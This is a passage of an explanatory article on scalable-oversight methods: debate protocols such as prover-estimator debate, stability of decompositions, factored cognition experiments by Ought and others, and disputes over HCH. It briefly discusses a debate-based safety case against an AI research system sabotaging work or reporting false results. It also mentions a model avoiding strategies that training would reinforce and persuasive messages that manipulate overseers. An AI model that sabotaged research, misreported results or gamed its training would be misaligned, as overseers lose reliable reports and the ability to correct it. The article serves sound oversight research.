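People don't always give the same answer to a question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers at random, with fixed probabilities. The debate then works as follows:

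1. For each step of M, Alice states the probability that its result is "yes".
2. Alice and Bob jointly generate a random number that neither controls, and this determines the result for that step.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then collects a sample of answers to that one question, and Alice loses if her probability is too far off.
4. If Bob never stops the debate, M's final result stands.

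In their example, a researcher wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction in the plan is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves out a study and says three quarters of people would see such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. The debate verifies how people would judge the study, and that judgment may be wrong.

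Small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up over a long computation. To limit this, the theorem assumes that M is *K-Lipschitz*, which means that if every probability in the human's answers shifts by at most some amount, the probability of M's final answer shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², but for a fixed K it doesn't depend on how long M runs. With K = 1, the published rules require about 20 million answers to the disputed question. This figure comes from constants chosen for a proof, so it isn't a good estimate of what a practical version would need.

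In a further version, Alice also proposes the plan. The researcher asks only whether caffeine helps, and M becomes the instruction to check that every step of Alice's plan is clearly justified and then carry out the plan. The answer counts as "yes" if some plan passes the check and leads to "yes". But another plan, perhaps one that includes different studies, might also pass and lead to "no". Debates could then verify that each answer has its own acceptable plan supporting it. Letting the AI choose the plan makes M more flexible, but M may no longer determine a single verdict.

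All these theorems assume that the oracle's answers are true and that the debaters can predict them very accurately. During training, only the judge's questions go to real people, and the debaters rely on their own predictions of what people would say. When the trained system is in use, no human takes part, and the developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. Because the oracle is random, it can represent people who disagree or are inconsistent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work if the human is wrong about some questions.

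### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed rules under which Alice no longer has to write out the whole argument. Alice is now the *prover*, who breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob is the *estimator*, who only has to say how likely each subclaim is. The rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* are roughly these:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is "yes". Alice gets a small initial reward if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
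2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then lists a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
3. Bob states probabilities for the subclaims. If these don't fit his earlier probability for the whole, Alice gains points at Bob's expense, provided she predicted the direction of the mismatch. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses points.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with it in the same way, for higher stakes.
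5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities in the comparison.

Under the older rules Bob had to find the false step, but here Alice has to find a step where Bob's probability is off, so Bob wins if neither of them can locate the flaw. Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false, which fits his earlier judgment that the whole argument fails. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, he is off by about one point. She therefore earns very little from the argument.

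The same approach deals with large numbers that are hard to factor. Alice claims that one of these numbers is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but he doesn't know its factors. Under the older rules he would have to factor the number to win, but now he can spread his doubt over the ranges. Barnes and Christiano had used a similar example, but didn't expect it to fool a judge in an ordinary debate, because Bob could explain that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors.

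The proof shows that for any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy for choosing probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, and it takes only somewhat more computation than hers. How much more depends heavily on how many subclaims she lists at a time. With q subclaims, the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the guarantee is practical only when Alice lists few subclaims at a time.

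The guarantee is also an average over questions. It applies to *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then chooses his best response. If some decomposition is stable in the sense defined below, and Alice can answer every subquestion in it, she answers nearly all questions correctly in every such equilibrium. The theorem treats the human judgment in the last round as ground truth, and the paper lists systematic human error among the problems that future rules should address.

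### How stable an argument has to be

*Stability* measures how much errors in the subanswers can affect the combined answer. The decomposition is *ρ-stable* at a node if the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε and every pattern of random errors. The theorem requires ρ-stability at every node that the debate might visit.

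The pattern of errors matters because errors can be arranged to do as much damage as possible. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 papers support it, at least 17 of them have to be wrong before the majority changes. The most damaging pattern is for exactly 17 to go wrong together, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough, so the most damaging pattern is for exactly one to go wrong at a time, and ρ is 50.

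| What the claim depends on | ρ | Highest chance of a wrong total if each answer is wrong at most 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 papers, when 66 support it | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| A majority of 99 papers, when 50 support it | 50 | 50% |
| All 99 steps of a proof | 99 | 99% |

An honest Alice can lose if her argument is unstable. Suppose that exactly 50 papers support the claim and she knows that all 50 are sound. Bob says that exactly one of them is wrong, which would leave no majority, and gives each a 2% chance of being wrong. Whichever paper Alice picks, he is off by only two percentage points. With 66 supporting papers, he would have to give each about a 26% chance of being wrong to deny the majority, and Alice could get him penalized for an error of that size.

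Bob responds to the honest argument with 50 papers the same way he responds to an obfuscated argument, so the rules reject both. Rejection means only that the debate hasn't established the claim, which may still be true, so the developer should treat the result as no answer. The developer can notice when this happens across a set of questions, because Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold.

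Alice needs only one stable decomposition for each question, and training should lead her to use it, since she loses on average with unstable ones. For some questions, she may not be able to find one. A mathematical proof is a typical unstable case because it fails if any step fails. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and debate only the rest. The hope is that most other arguments are stable because they rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law. But nobody has shown how many important questions can be argued this way.

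Stability only limits how fast errors grow. In a tree three levels deep with ρ = 4, human answers that are each wrong 1% of the time can make the nodes above them wrong 4% of the time, then 16%, then 64% at the top. Independent mistakes would almost never combine to produce this worst case, but a bias that affects many of the human's answers at once could come much closer to it.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected definition, given above, uses the probability that each answer, taken by itself, is wrong.

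### How little of a debate the judge has to read

Two results from 2026 deal with how much work judging takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts how many bits of the transcript a judge has to inspect. It assumes that the judge's decision is a fixed calculation made of simple logical operations. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every operation. Bob names one output that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice and then three more bits, which are that output and the operation's two inputs.

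If the calculation has s operations, the judge reads about log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion. In general, the judge can't read much less. If the answer to a question depends on all n of its bits, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits, and letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

The result doesn't help with obfuscation, because the debaters have unlimited computing power and Bob can always find a wrong operation if there is one. It also counts bits of text and leaves out human judgment, since the judge is a program that never makes a mistake. The paper leaves open how the count would change if some steps required asking a human about values.

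### Rules that make honesty a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves on prover-estimator debate for the same class of stable questions. Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, but now she must state an answer to each. She loses at once if her answers don't imply the original claim. She also loses if Bob shows that her decomposition is less stable than an agreed limit ρ allows. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues with it, until a human judges the last one.

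Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or whether any are. He only has to work out how much the total depends on each answer and choose a subclaim with corresponding probabilities. For example, if Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, he picks one of those 66 subclaims at random. If a majority of the papers don't actually support the claim, at least 17 of the 66 subclaims are false, so he picks a false one at least about 26% of the time. In general, if Alice's claim is false and her decomposition passes the stability check, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

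A single debate over d levels therefore catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, which is 1 in 64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. An honest Alice who can find a stable tree and answer its questions never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a false answer. Running the debate 293 times catches a false answer with 99% probability. This is far less work than checking all 970,299 leaves of a three-level tree with 99 subclaims at each node. A developer can raise ρ to allow more sensitive arguments, but then needs many more debates.

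These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, they hold for each question rather than on average over many. Second, honesty is a dominant strategy for both players, so Bob's instructions stay the same whatever Alice does. In prover-estimator debate, his winning strategy depends on hers, possibly in a complicated way. According to the paper, which reports no experiments, training towards a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable in practice.

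The paper also proves that no other rules can do much better on these trees. Even if the judge sees the whole tree and Bob is honest and helps, the two together need on the order of ρ^d human judgments to be reliably right. This holds as long as they can use human judgment only by asking questions and getting answers. Some methods for checking computations avoid such limits by examining the computation's code, but nobody can examine a human's judgment that way.

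The theorem again treats human judgments as correct by definition. With real judges, the rule that one loss exposes Alice would be unreliable. If a judge made independent mistakes on 1% of the final questions, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. A developer would have to compare how often Alice loses with how often the judge errs, and the theorem doesn't cover this comparison.

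The debaters agree in advance on a simple rule for combining subanswers, such as a majority vote. The rule may reject some decompositions. The protocol also assumes that any decomposition the rule accepts leads to the right answer when the subanswers are right, so two accepted decompositions of the same question can't give different answers. The traveller's circular preferences violate this assumption if the rule accepts both orders of comparison. To use the protocol, someone would first have to exclude one of the orders, which amounts to choosing M.

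### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show what a developer would have to add to such theorems. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company, and their worry is that it might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

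- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
- Near an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The theorems about debate support only the second claim, and only with further assumptions. One is that human judgments, or a model's simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach a judge. The theorems make this true by definition, but Buhl and colleagues say the developer needs evidence for it. The first claim is also hard to support, because a model might avoid trying strategies that training would reinforce, and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to rule this out. They don't think anyone can currently make a strong case of this kind, but they hope better techniques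 will change that.

They restrict the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias there. They exclude questions that involve value judgments, so their safety case would not cover choosing between two transit systems, which means weighing cost against usefulness.

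## How the choice of decomposition changes the answer

The theorems about debate take a computation as given, so someone has to decide in advance how to split each question. For many kinds of judgment, different sensible splits can lead to different answers, even when each worker does their own part well. In arithmetic, every sensible split leads to the same answer, so the choice affects only the amount of work.

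### When all decompositions agree

Suppose that every question q has a correct answer, t(q), that doesn't depend on the procedure. Call a step in a tree *truth-preserving* if it gives the correct answer whenever the subanswers it uses are correct. A leaf uses no subanswers, so for a leaf this just means answering correctly. If a tree is finite and all its steps are truth-preserving, it returns t(q):

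1. The leaves are correct.
2. A node that consults only leaves gets correct subanswers, so its own answer is correct.
3. The same reasoning applies one level up, and so on. Every chain of subquestions ends, so it eventually covers the question at the top.

Any two trees of this kind give the same answer to q, even if they share no subquestions. For 351 × 5019, Hugh gets 1,761,669 whether he adds 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019 or adds 350 × 5019 and 5019.

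Now suppose Hugh gets the right products from his copies but always forgets to carry when he adds. The first split then gives 1,750,669 and the second gives 1,751,669. Hugh, the question and his bad habit are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the split.

This condition is stricter than weak factored cognition because it requires every tree that someone might choose to be sound, rather than just one checkable tree for each question. In practice, the trees only have to be nearly sound. If each of two trees is wrong on at most 5% of a set of yes-or-no questions, they disagree on at most 10% of them. How accurate the leaves must be to keep the error rate this low depends on the stability of each tree.

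If two decomposition trees disagree about a question that has a correct answer, at least one of them contains a faulty step, and a developer can learn this without knowing the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both trees may rely on the same faulty leaf.

Even if a question has no correct answer independent of the procedure, different decomposition trees can still give the same answer, as long as some fixed assignment of answers fits every allowed step. No such assignment exists for the traveller with circular preferences, so the answer depends on the order of comparison.

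### Good work on every part, and a wrong total

Suppose nine engineers have reviewed a design for a transit system, and four of them recommend it. The question is whether most of them do, so the correct answer is no. Nobody has time to read more than three reviews, so three workers each read a different three and say whether most of those recommend the design. A fourth worker gives the majority answer from their three replies.

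The result depends on how the four favourable reviews fall into the groups. There are 126 ways to place them:

| Favourable reviews in each group | Replies from the groups | Final answer | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 0 | Yes, yes, no | Yes | 27 |
| 3, 1, 0 | Yes, no, no | No | 18 |
| 2, 1, 1 | Yes, no, no | No | 81 |

A random grouping therefore gives the wrong answer about 21% of the time, and someone who knows the reviews and controls the grouping can get either answer. The workers make no mistakes, but the rule for combining their replies causes errors because a majority of group majorities isn't always an overall majority.

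More levels make this worse. With k levels of groups of three, 2^k favourable reviews out of 3^k can be enough for a final "yes". With ten levels, that is 1,024 out of 59,049, or 1.7%.

The workers could fix the problem by reporting how many favourable reviews they found. The counts add up to four out of nine under any grouping. So whether the decomposition matters can depend on how much a reply may contain.

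Decomposition can also change the answer when workers are uncertain. Suppose a trip to Alaska works only if the passport arrives, the flight runs, the lodge is open and the road is clear. Four workers each examine one condition, judge it 80% likely, and answer "yes" because that is more likely than not. The person at the top sees four yeses and approves the trip. But if the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so a single worker who considered them together would say no.

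Grouping the conditions in pairs doesn't help if the workers still reply with a yes or no. Each pair is 64% likely to hold, so both replies are "yes" again. If the workers report probabilities instead, multiplying them gives 41% under any grouping. But multiplying is only valid if the conditions are independent. If a single storm could block the flight, the road, the lodge and the post, all four conditions might hold or fail together, and the right figure would be 80%. When each of the four conditions is 80% likely, the chance that all hold can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The four numbers alone aren't enough to determine it, so the workers would also have to report what their estimates depend on.

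### Unpacking an event raises its probability

In both examples, the answer at each leaf stays the same whichever tree it belongs to. People's actual estimates also change with the way someone describes the parts. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) built a theory of this effect in *Support Theory*. They assume that people attach a degree of support, s, to the *description* of an event, and judge the probability of A rather than B as

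s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A₁ and A₂ are two separate ways for A to happen, and together they cover all of A, the theory says that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or given little weight. Suppose "the trip goes wrong" has support 1 and "the trip goes well" has support 4, so a person puts the chance of trouble at 20%. If asked separately about a late passport, a cancelled flight and illness, the same person might assign them support of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The total support for trouble is then 1.5, which raises its probability to 27%.

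In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the question listed accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. The two higher totals add up to 126%, so listing causes separately can't simply have made the estimates more accurate.

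These experiments varied how an event was broken down while keeping the event the same. The students were making single estimates rather than working in a tree of subquestions, but the results suggest that a tree with ten subquestions about how a plan could fail and one about how it could succeed will make the plan look riskier than a tree with the opposite balance. Each worker may answer sincerely and have no way of noticing the imbalance.

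### Ought's experiments with people

Ought's first trials of factored cognition, reported in a July 2018 progress update, were informal experiments in which a single user built trees of questions and answers with a prototype called Mosaic. Someone who writes a question and then answers its subquestions remembers what the subquestions are for. Ought therefore planned a test in which a manager would hand out tasks to about five participants, to learn how much harder the work becomes when participants are truly isolated from one another.

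From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay in which people solved programming puzzles. A typical puzzle asks for the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are also cubes. According to *Solving math problems by relay*, each player worked for ten minutes and then passed the code to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. The teams solved some of the puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

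A player who commented on the write-up said that reading sometimes took the whole ten minutes, because earlier players had left a ten-page document with everything they had tried and no clear next step. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task. For example, one puzzle about primes needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Finding a bug was harder to hand off as a separate task, because it often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

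This suggests that how a puzzle was split made a large difference to whether a team finished. But the relay compared teams with individuals, not two splits of the same puzzle. One of the organizers thought the relay didn't show much about factored cognition, because the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software might have caused the teams' difficulties.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) came closer to varying the decomposition. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotes. A second expert who had also read the review added quotes that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated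 how likely it was to be valid.

Ought used two settings to turn these estimates into a verdict. The first was a percentile, which determined whether to use a low, middling or high estimate from the judges of each step. The second was a threshold that this estimate had to exceed. A claim counted as true only if every step passed, so the verdict depended only on the step with the lowest estimate. This rule ignores how doubts add up over several steps, as does the rule in the Alaska example.

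The main analysis used the 49 of the 51 claims that had at least four judgments on every step, a total of 2,722 judgments. Judges evaluated each claim in three forms. In the table, precision is the share of claims passed as true that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that passed.

| Depth | Form of the argument | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
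| 1 | The claim, with quotes for and against | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | Subclaims, each with quotes for and against | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Every row uses the same questions and has ordinary participants as judges, though not always the same individuals. But depth 0 also leaves out all the evidence, so the fairest comparison is between depths 1 and 2. Depth-2 trees passed ten true claims and one false one, while depth-1 trees passed nine true and two false. Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data, and says the results don't show whether depths 1 and 2 differ significantly.

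The rule for combining the judges' estimates is part of the decomposition, and changing only that rule, with the same depth-2 trees and estimates, has a clearer effect. Verdicts were 67% accurate using the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29%, but 55% accurate using the median and a threshold of 75%. Each rule passed ten claims as true, but nine of those passed by the first rule were actually true, compared with six for the second. At least six of the 49 verdicts must therefore differ between the two rules.

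The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and most steps averaged above 50% even when the claim was false.

Some arguments for false claims succeeded because the context that would have refuted them didn't fit into a step. One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. Ought put the probability of this kind of claim above 60% given such a quote alone, but below 10% given the whole review. The evidence against the claim was spread over several passages, and the second expert could reply only with short quotes.

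Another false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political points and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. Judges missed that the subclaims didn't imply the claim, and no quote from the review could show this directly.

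True claims could also fail when the evidence for them was spread across a long passage. One review never said outright that the film was good, but a long paragraph of sympathetic description made this clear. No single sentence conveyed much of that, so a small tree of short quotes couldn't either. Ought expected larger trees to help, but hadn't tested them.

### The same model with different decompositions

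Language models are more convenient to study than people because researchers can repeat a question without the model retaining anything from the previous attempt. In early experiments with GPT-3, EleutherAI, an AI research group, compared direct answers to arithmetic problems with answers worked out one operation at a time. On the easiest problems, accuracy was 15.40% for direct answers and 66.35% for stepwise ones. With two further layers of nesting, accuracy fell to 1.60% and 17.20%, respectively.

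The model and the type of problem stayed the same, so breaking up the work changed many answers. The fall from 66% to 17% shows how quickly errors accumulate when every step has to be right. On harder word problems, GPT-3's accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options, even after it was shown worked examples. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps were still too difficult.

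In 2023, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used one of Anthropic's models to compare three ways of working on 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

- In *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in ordinary prose and then answers.
- In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text.
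- In *factored decomposition*, it writes subquestions, and separate copies answer them without seeing the original question. The model then combines the replies.

Both kinds of decomposition can split the question "Did The Shins form before Paramore?" into questions about when each band formed. Under factored decomposition, the copy that supplies the date for The Shins isn't given any indication that the date will be compared with Paramore's.

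Radhakrishnan and colleagues also ran two tests. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question. In the other, the researchers inserted a mistake into the written reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Answers changed by an inserted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 64.7% | 9.6% |
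| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 56.5% | 28.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 72.6% | 33.6% |

Isolation made the model less accurate on ordinary questions, partly because some subquestions made no sense without their context. But it made the model more accurate when the question contained a misleading hint, since most copies were not given the hint. So the best method depends on whether the context is informative or misleading. A second kind of bias, in which the correct option in every worked example was "A", had little effect on any of the three methods.

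The last column is relevant to error-checking because when a final answer depends heavily on the written steps, a person who reads them learns more about how the model reached it. However, a wrong step is then also more likely to produce a wrong answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues wanted reasoning that reflects what the model is actually doing.

This experiment did hold the questions and the answering model fixed while varying the decomposition. But average accuracies don't show how often the methods gave different answers to the same question. Chain of thought was wrong on 14.0% of the questions and factored decomposition on 18.2%. If factored decomposition missed every question that chain of thought missed, exactly one of the two would be right on only 4.2% of the questions. If they never missed the same question, exactly one would be right on 32.2%. Even the two methods with nearly equal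 accuracy could have differed in this way on up to 28.4%.

Measuring agreement would require counting the disagreements directly. It would also require running each method twice, because the model's answers were partly random and might have differed between two runs of the same method. The model also wrote its own subquestions each time, so the comparison mixes the effect of isolation with any differences in what the model asked.

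### When a model splits the question for a person

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) studied a system that divides the work of answering a question between a person and a model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, nine on average, and answered each with a stated confidence. People answered the subtasks where that confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined everything into one answer. They tested the system on 191 questions from eight datasets, chosen because the model was least sure of them.

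Compared with people working unaided, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It didn't change on any of the three datasets about detecting deception. It fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. Each figure is based on only a small number of questions.

The deception tasks failed because of how the model split them. In one kind, a person had to decide whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. If the conversation was about gardening, the model wrote subtasks about the gardening advice. People could have answered all of these correctly without learning anything about the AI's intentions. Correct subanswers therefore didn't determine the answer to the original question, so the combining step was not truth-preserving.

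The gain on long passages is also hard to attribute to the people, because the system passed only 0.5% of the subtasks for those passages to a person and the model answered nearly all of them. The experiment therefore changed the answerer as well as the decomposition. Xu and colleagues tested only one way of splitting questions, and they compared the accuracy of two systems.

A follow-up study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), tried to keep the original question in view by having Google's Gemini state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask related to it. Gemini could also split unresolved subtasks further, and a person reviewed the final response. The study covered 3,957 questions from eight datasets related to AI safety. Three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the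 group's answer.

Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% for unaided people to 64.5% for people given the subtasks. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right when it worked alone, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong. Unaided people were right where Gemini was wrong on 13.2% of all questions, and with the subtasks this figure works out to about 8%.

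Many answers changed with the decomposition, mostly towards Gemini's, although the two averages are very close. On one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance, so people were mainly reviewing its work. Shi and colleagues treat these as observational comparisons and don't claim that the assistance caused the changes. As in the earlier study, they compared people alone with people and a model together, so the results can't separate the effect of splitting a question from the effect of seeing the model's answers.

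An overseer should still be concerned about letting the supervised model choose the subquestions, because the overseer's verdict is most useful when it differs from the model's for good reason, and such cases became rarer.

### The dispute over problem factorization

The alignment researcher John Wentworth doubts that factored cognition, which he calls *problem factorization*, works in general. He accepts that some tasks split well, such as making goods on a production line. But to align an AI system this way, people would have to split whatever problems came up, then split the parts, and so on, and a single part that nobody can split may ruin the result.

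Wentworth says the point of factorization is that each person should only have to do a small and simple task. He therefore thinks it misses the point to object that a group of 100 people can do anything one person can do in a month by having one member do all the work.

If he is right, trees for the hardest questions will contain steps that no worker can do reliably. The condition for agreement then fails, and two trees could easily contain errors in different places and return different answers.

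Much of Wentworth's evidence comes from companies and other organizations, which have trouble coordinating even when they can afford plenty of staff. Wei Dai objected that the copies in HCH, unlike employees, all want the same thing and their labour is free. In the economic theories he had studied, inefficiencies in firms and markets come from people having different interests, so most of these inefficiencies should disappear if everyone had the same interests.

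Wentworth answered that coordination is also a problem of information. Even if everybody shares a goal, somebody has to work out which contributions are valuable and what each one requires. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another commenter supported him with an example from a shared house early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about risky activities, then switched to charging one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. They trusted each other to be honest under both systems, but they made decisions much faster with the charge because everyone knew the dollar cost of their choices to the others.

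Wei Dai agreed that prices can carry information, but pointed out that detailed, labour-intensive work may not be a problem for a tree with unlimited free labour. He was sceptical of HCH himself, but thought Wentworth still hadn't explained why shared goals and free labour wouldn't be enough.

Wentworth's other argument is about which messages get passed up the tree. Suppose a copy far down ignores its task and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, the next copy may pass it on whether or not it is true. Copies higher up choose among many such messages, so the ones that reach the top are the best at getting passed on, even if no copy has bad intentions.

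The strength of this effect would depend on the decomposition. Suppose one leaf in a million produces such a message. A tree five levels deep with 100 subquestions at every node has ten billion leaves, so we should expect about 10,000 of these messages. A tree of the same depth with ten subquestions at every node has 100,000 leaves, and most such trees would contain none. The same human could then give a sensible verdict with the smaller tree and a manipulated one with the larger.

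One commenter suggested putting the humans in a science laboratory, where they could check many of the claims by experiment. Another proposed using 90% or 99% of the tree's labour to organize and monitor the rest, which would be far too expensive for a company but perhaps not for a tree of free copies. Wentworth replied that the tree would have to work out *how* to organize itself, which seems about as hard as the alignment problem the tree was supposed to solve.

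A more optimistic commenter compared the tree to the immune system, which protects the body although no single cell understands how. Immune cells share the same genes, as HCH's copies share the same mind, and the body can make billions of them a day. The commenter thought we can infer little about a tree of 2^100 perfectly cooperative copies from our intuitions about bureaucracies.

Wentworth replied that it is easy to use a very large number of humans in a way that doesn't help. Each human could act as a transistor, following a trivial rule, and together they could run any computer program, including an advanced AI. Such a tree might be extremely capable, but its answers would come from the program, and replacing the human with someone of very different values wouldn't change them. At this extreme, the decomposition determines the whole verdict.

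A separate objection is that some knowledge becomes relevant only later. In an ordinary meeting, someone may sit quietly until a colleague suggests an idea that they tried last week, and then explain why it failed. In factored cognition, each person delivers a report and leaves, so a copy that knows about the failed attempt may never hear the suggestion. Strong HCH lets Hugh go back to a copy he consulted earlier, but he first has to suspect that it knows something useful. The objector was only cautiously pessimistic, and one reply was that this kind of problem may be solvable.

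Small experiments with people won't easily settle the dispute. Ought had considered giving people who hadn't read a textbook tasks as hard as its most difficult exercises. One defender of the approach didn't expect a small group to manage this without further tricks, and doubted that Ought had expected it either. Ought's early plans included much larger trees, with software that would automate common ways of splitting questions and reuse earlier answers. On this view, a success would have been good evidence for factored cognition, but a failure by a few people with ten minutes each is weak evidence about what a tree with billions of nodes could do.

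## How the human's starting knowledge changes the answer

Changing only what the human knows at the start can change HCH's verdict, even when the equation, the budget and the rules for decomposition stay the same. Suppose we ask Hugh whether a clock on a navigation satellite keeps time with an identical clock on the ground. If he has studied relativity, he knows that the satellite's clock gains about 38 microseconds a day. If he hasn't, he will probably say that identical clocks run at the same speed, and he'll see no reason to ask his copies about it.

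In amplification or recursive decomposition, a human who realized he was ignorant could ask for help, and might work out what he doesn't know through a large tree of subquestions. In a debate, the two debaters can tell the judge what he is missing, but they choose what to tell him.

### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano made a guess about getting from no calculus to general relativity using a tree of people with ten levels, where each person has a day and ten queries. He began it with "Depends on the human". When cousin_it doubted the guess, he also asked how people at each level would spend their day, but that question got no reply.

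The case for optimism is that the copies in the tree can together write down more than any one of them can learn. For example, copies near the bottom can work out the slopes of particular curves, and copies above them can look for a rule that fits the results. Another copy can then use the rule without understanding its proof, as a student uses a table of derivatives.

The objection is that someone has to ask the right questions. A person who thinks for decades can revise the question after every answer, thousands of times, but each copy can revise it only ten times. Suppose each answer improves understanding by a fixed percentage, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions. If every answer from a copy's large subtree adds 50%, ten answers multiply the copy's understanding by about 58. A lone thinker who gains only 1% from each question multiplies it by about 21,000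 after a thousand questions. These percentages are invented, but they show how many small improvements can produce more understanding than a few large ones.

Hugh could ask his copies in the tree what to ask next. This helps only if they can answer, and finding the best question may be about as hard as solving the problem. Knowledge also gets lost between levels, because a copy may leave an important new concept out of its reply if nobody asked for it.

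A Hugh who already knows calculus avoids some of these difficulties, so the same tree should get further with him at the top. Nobody has tested either view with a tree close to this size.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Some people also have abilities they can't put into words. The usual example is the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story in which a friend gave him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. He had to find n and the house x for which the house numbers to its left add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

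The post discusses whether HCH could know everything that a theorem-proving program with Ramanujan's style of reasoning would know. Its author accepts that explicit verbal steps are good enough for *checking* Ramanujan's results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of them, but sees no reason why such steps would reproduce the intuitions behind those results. This is a bigger problem for HCH than for debate, where a debater can supply the result.

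A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that people exaggerate the flashes of insight, and showed how the street puzzle breaks down:

1. By the formula for adding up consecutive numbers, the two sides are equal when 2x² = n(n + 1).
2. This is the same as (2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1, which is a case of a famous equation named after John Pell.
3. Mathematicians routinely solve Pell's equation with continued fractions. Here the relevant one is √2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)).
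4. Cutting it off at different points gives fractions such as 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408. If we read each of these as (2n + 1)/2x, the last gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only solution in the required range.

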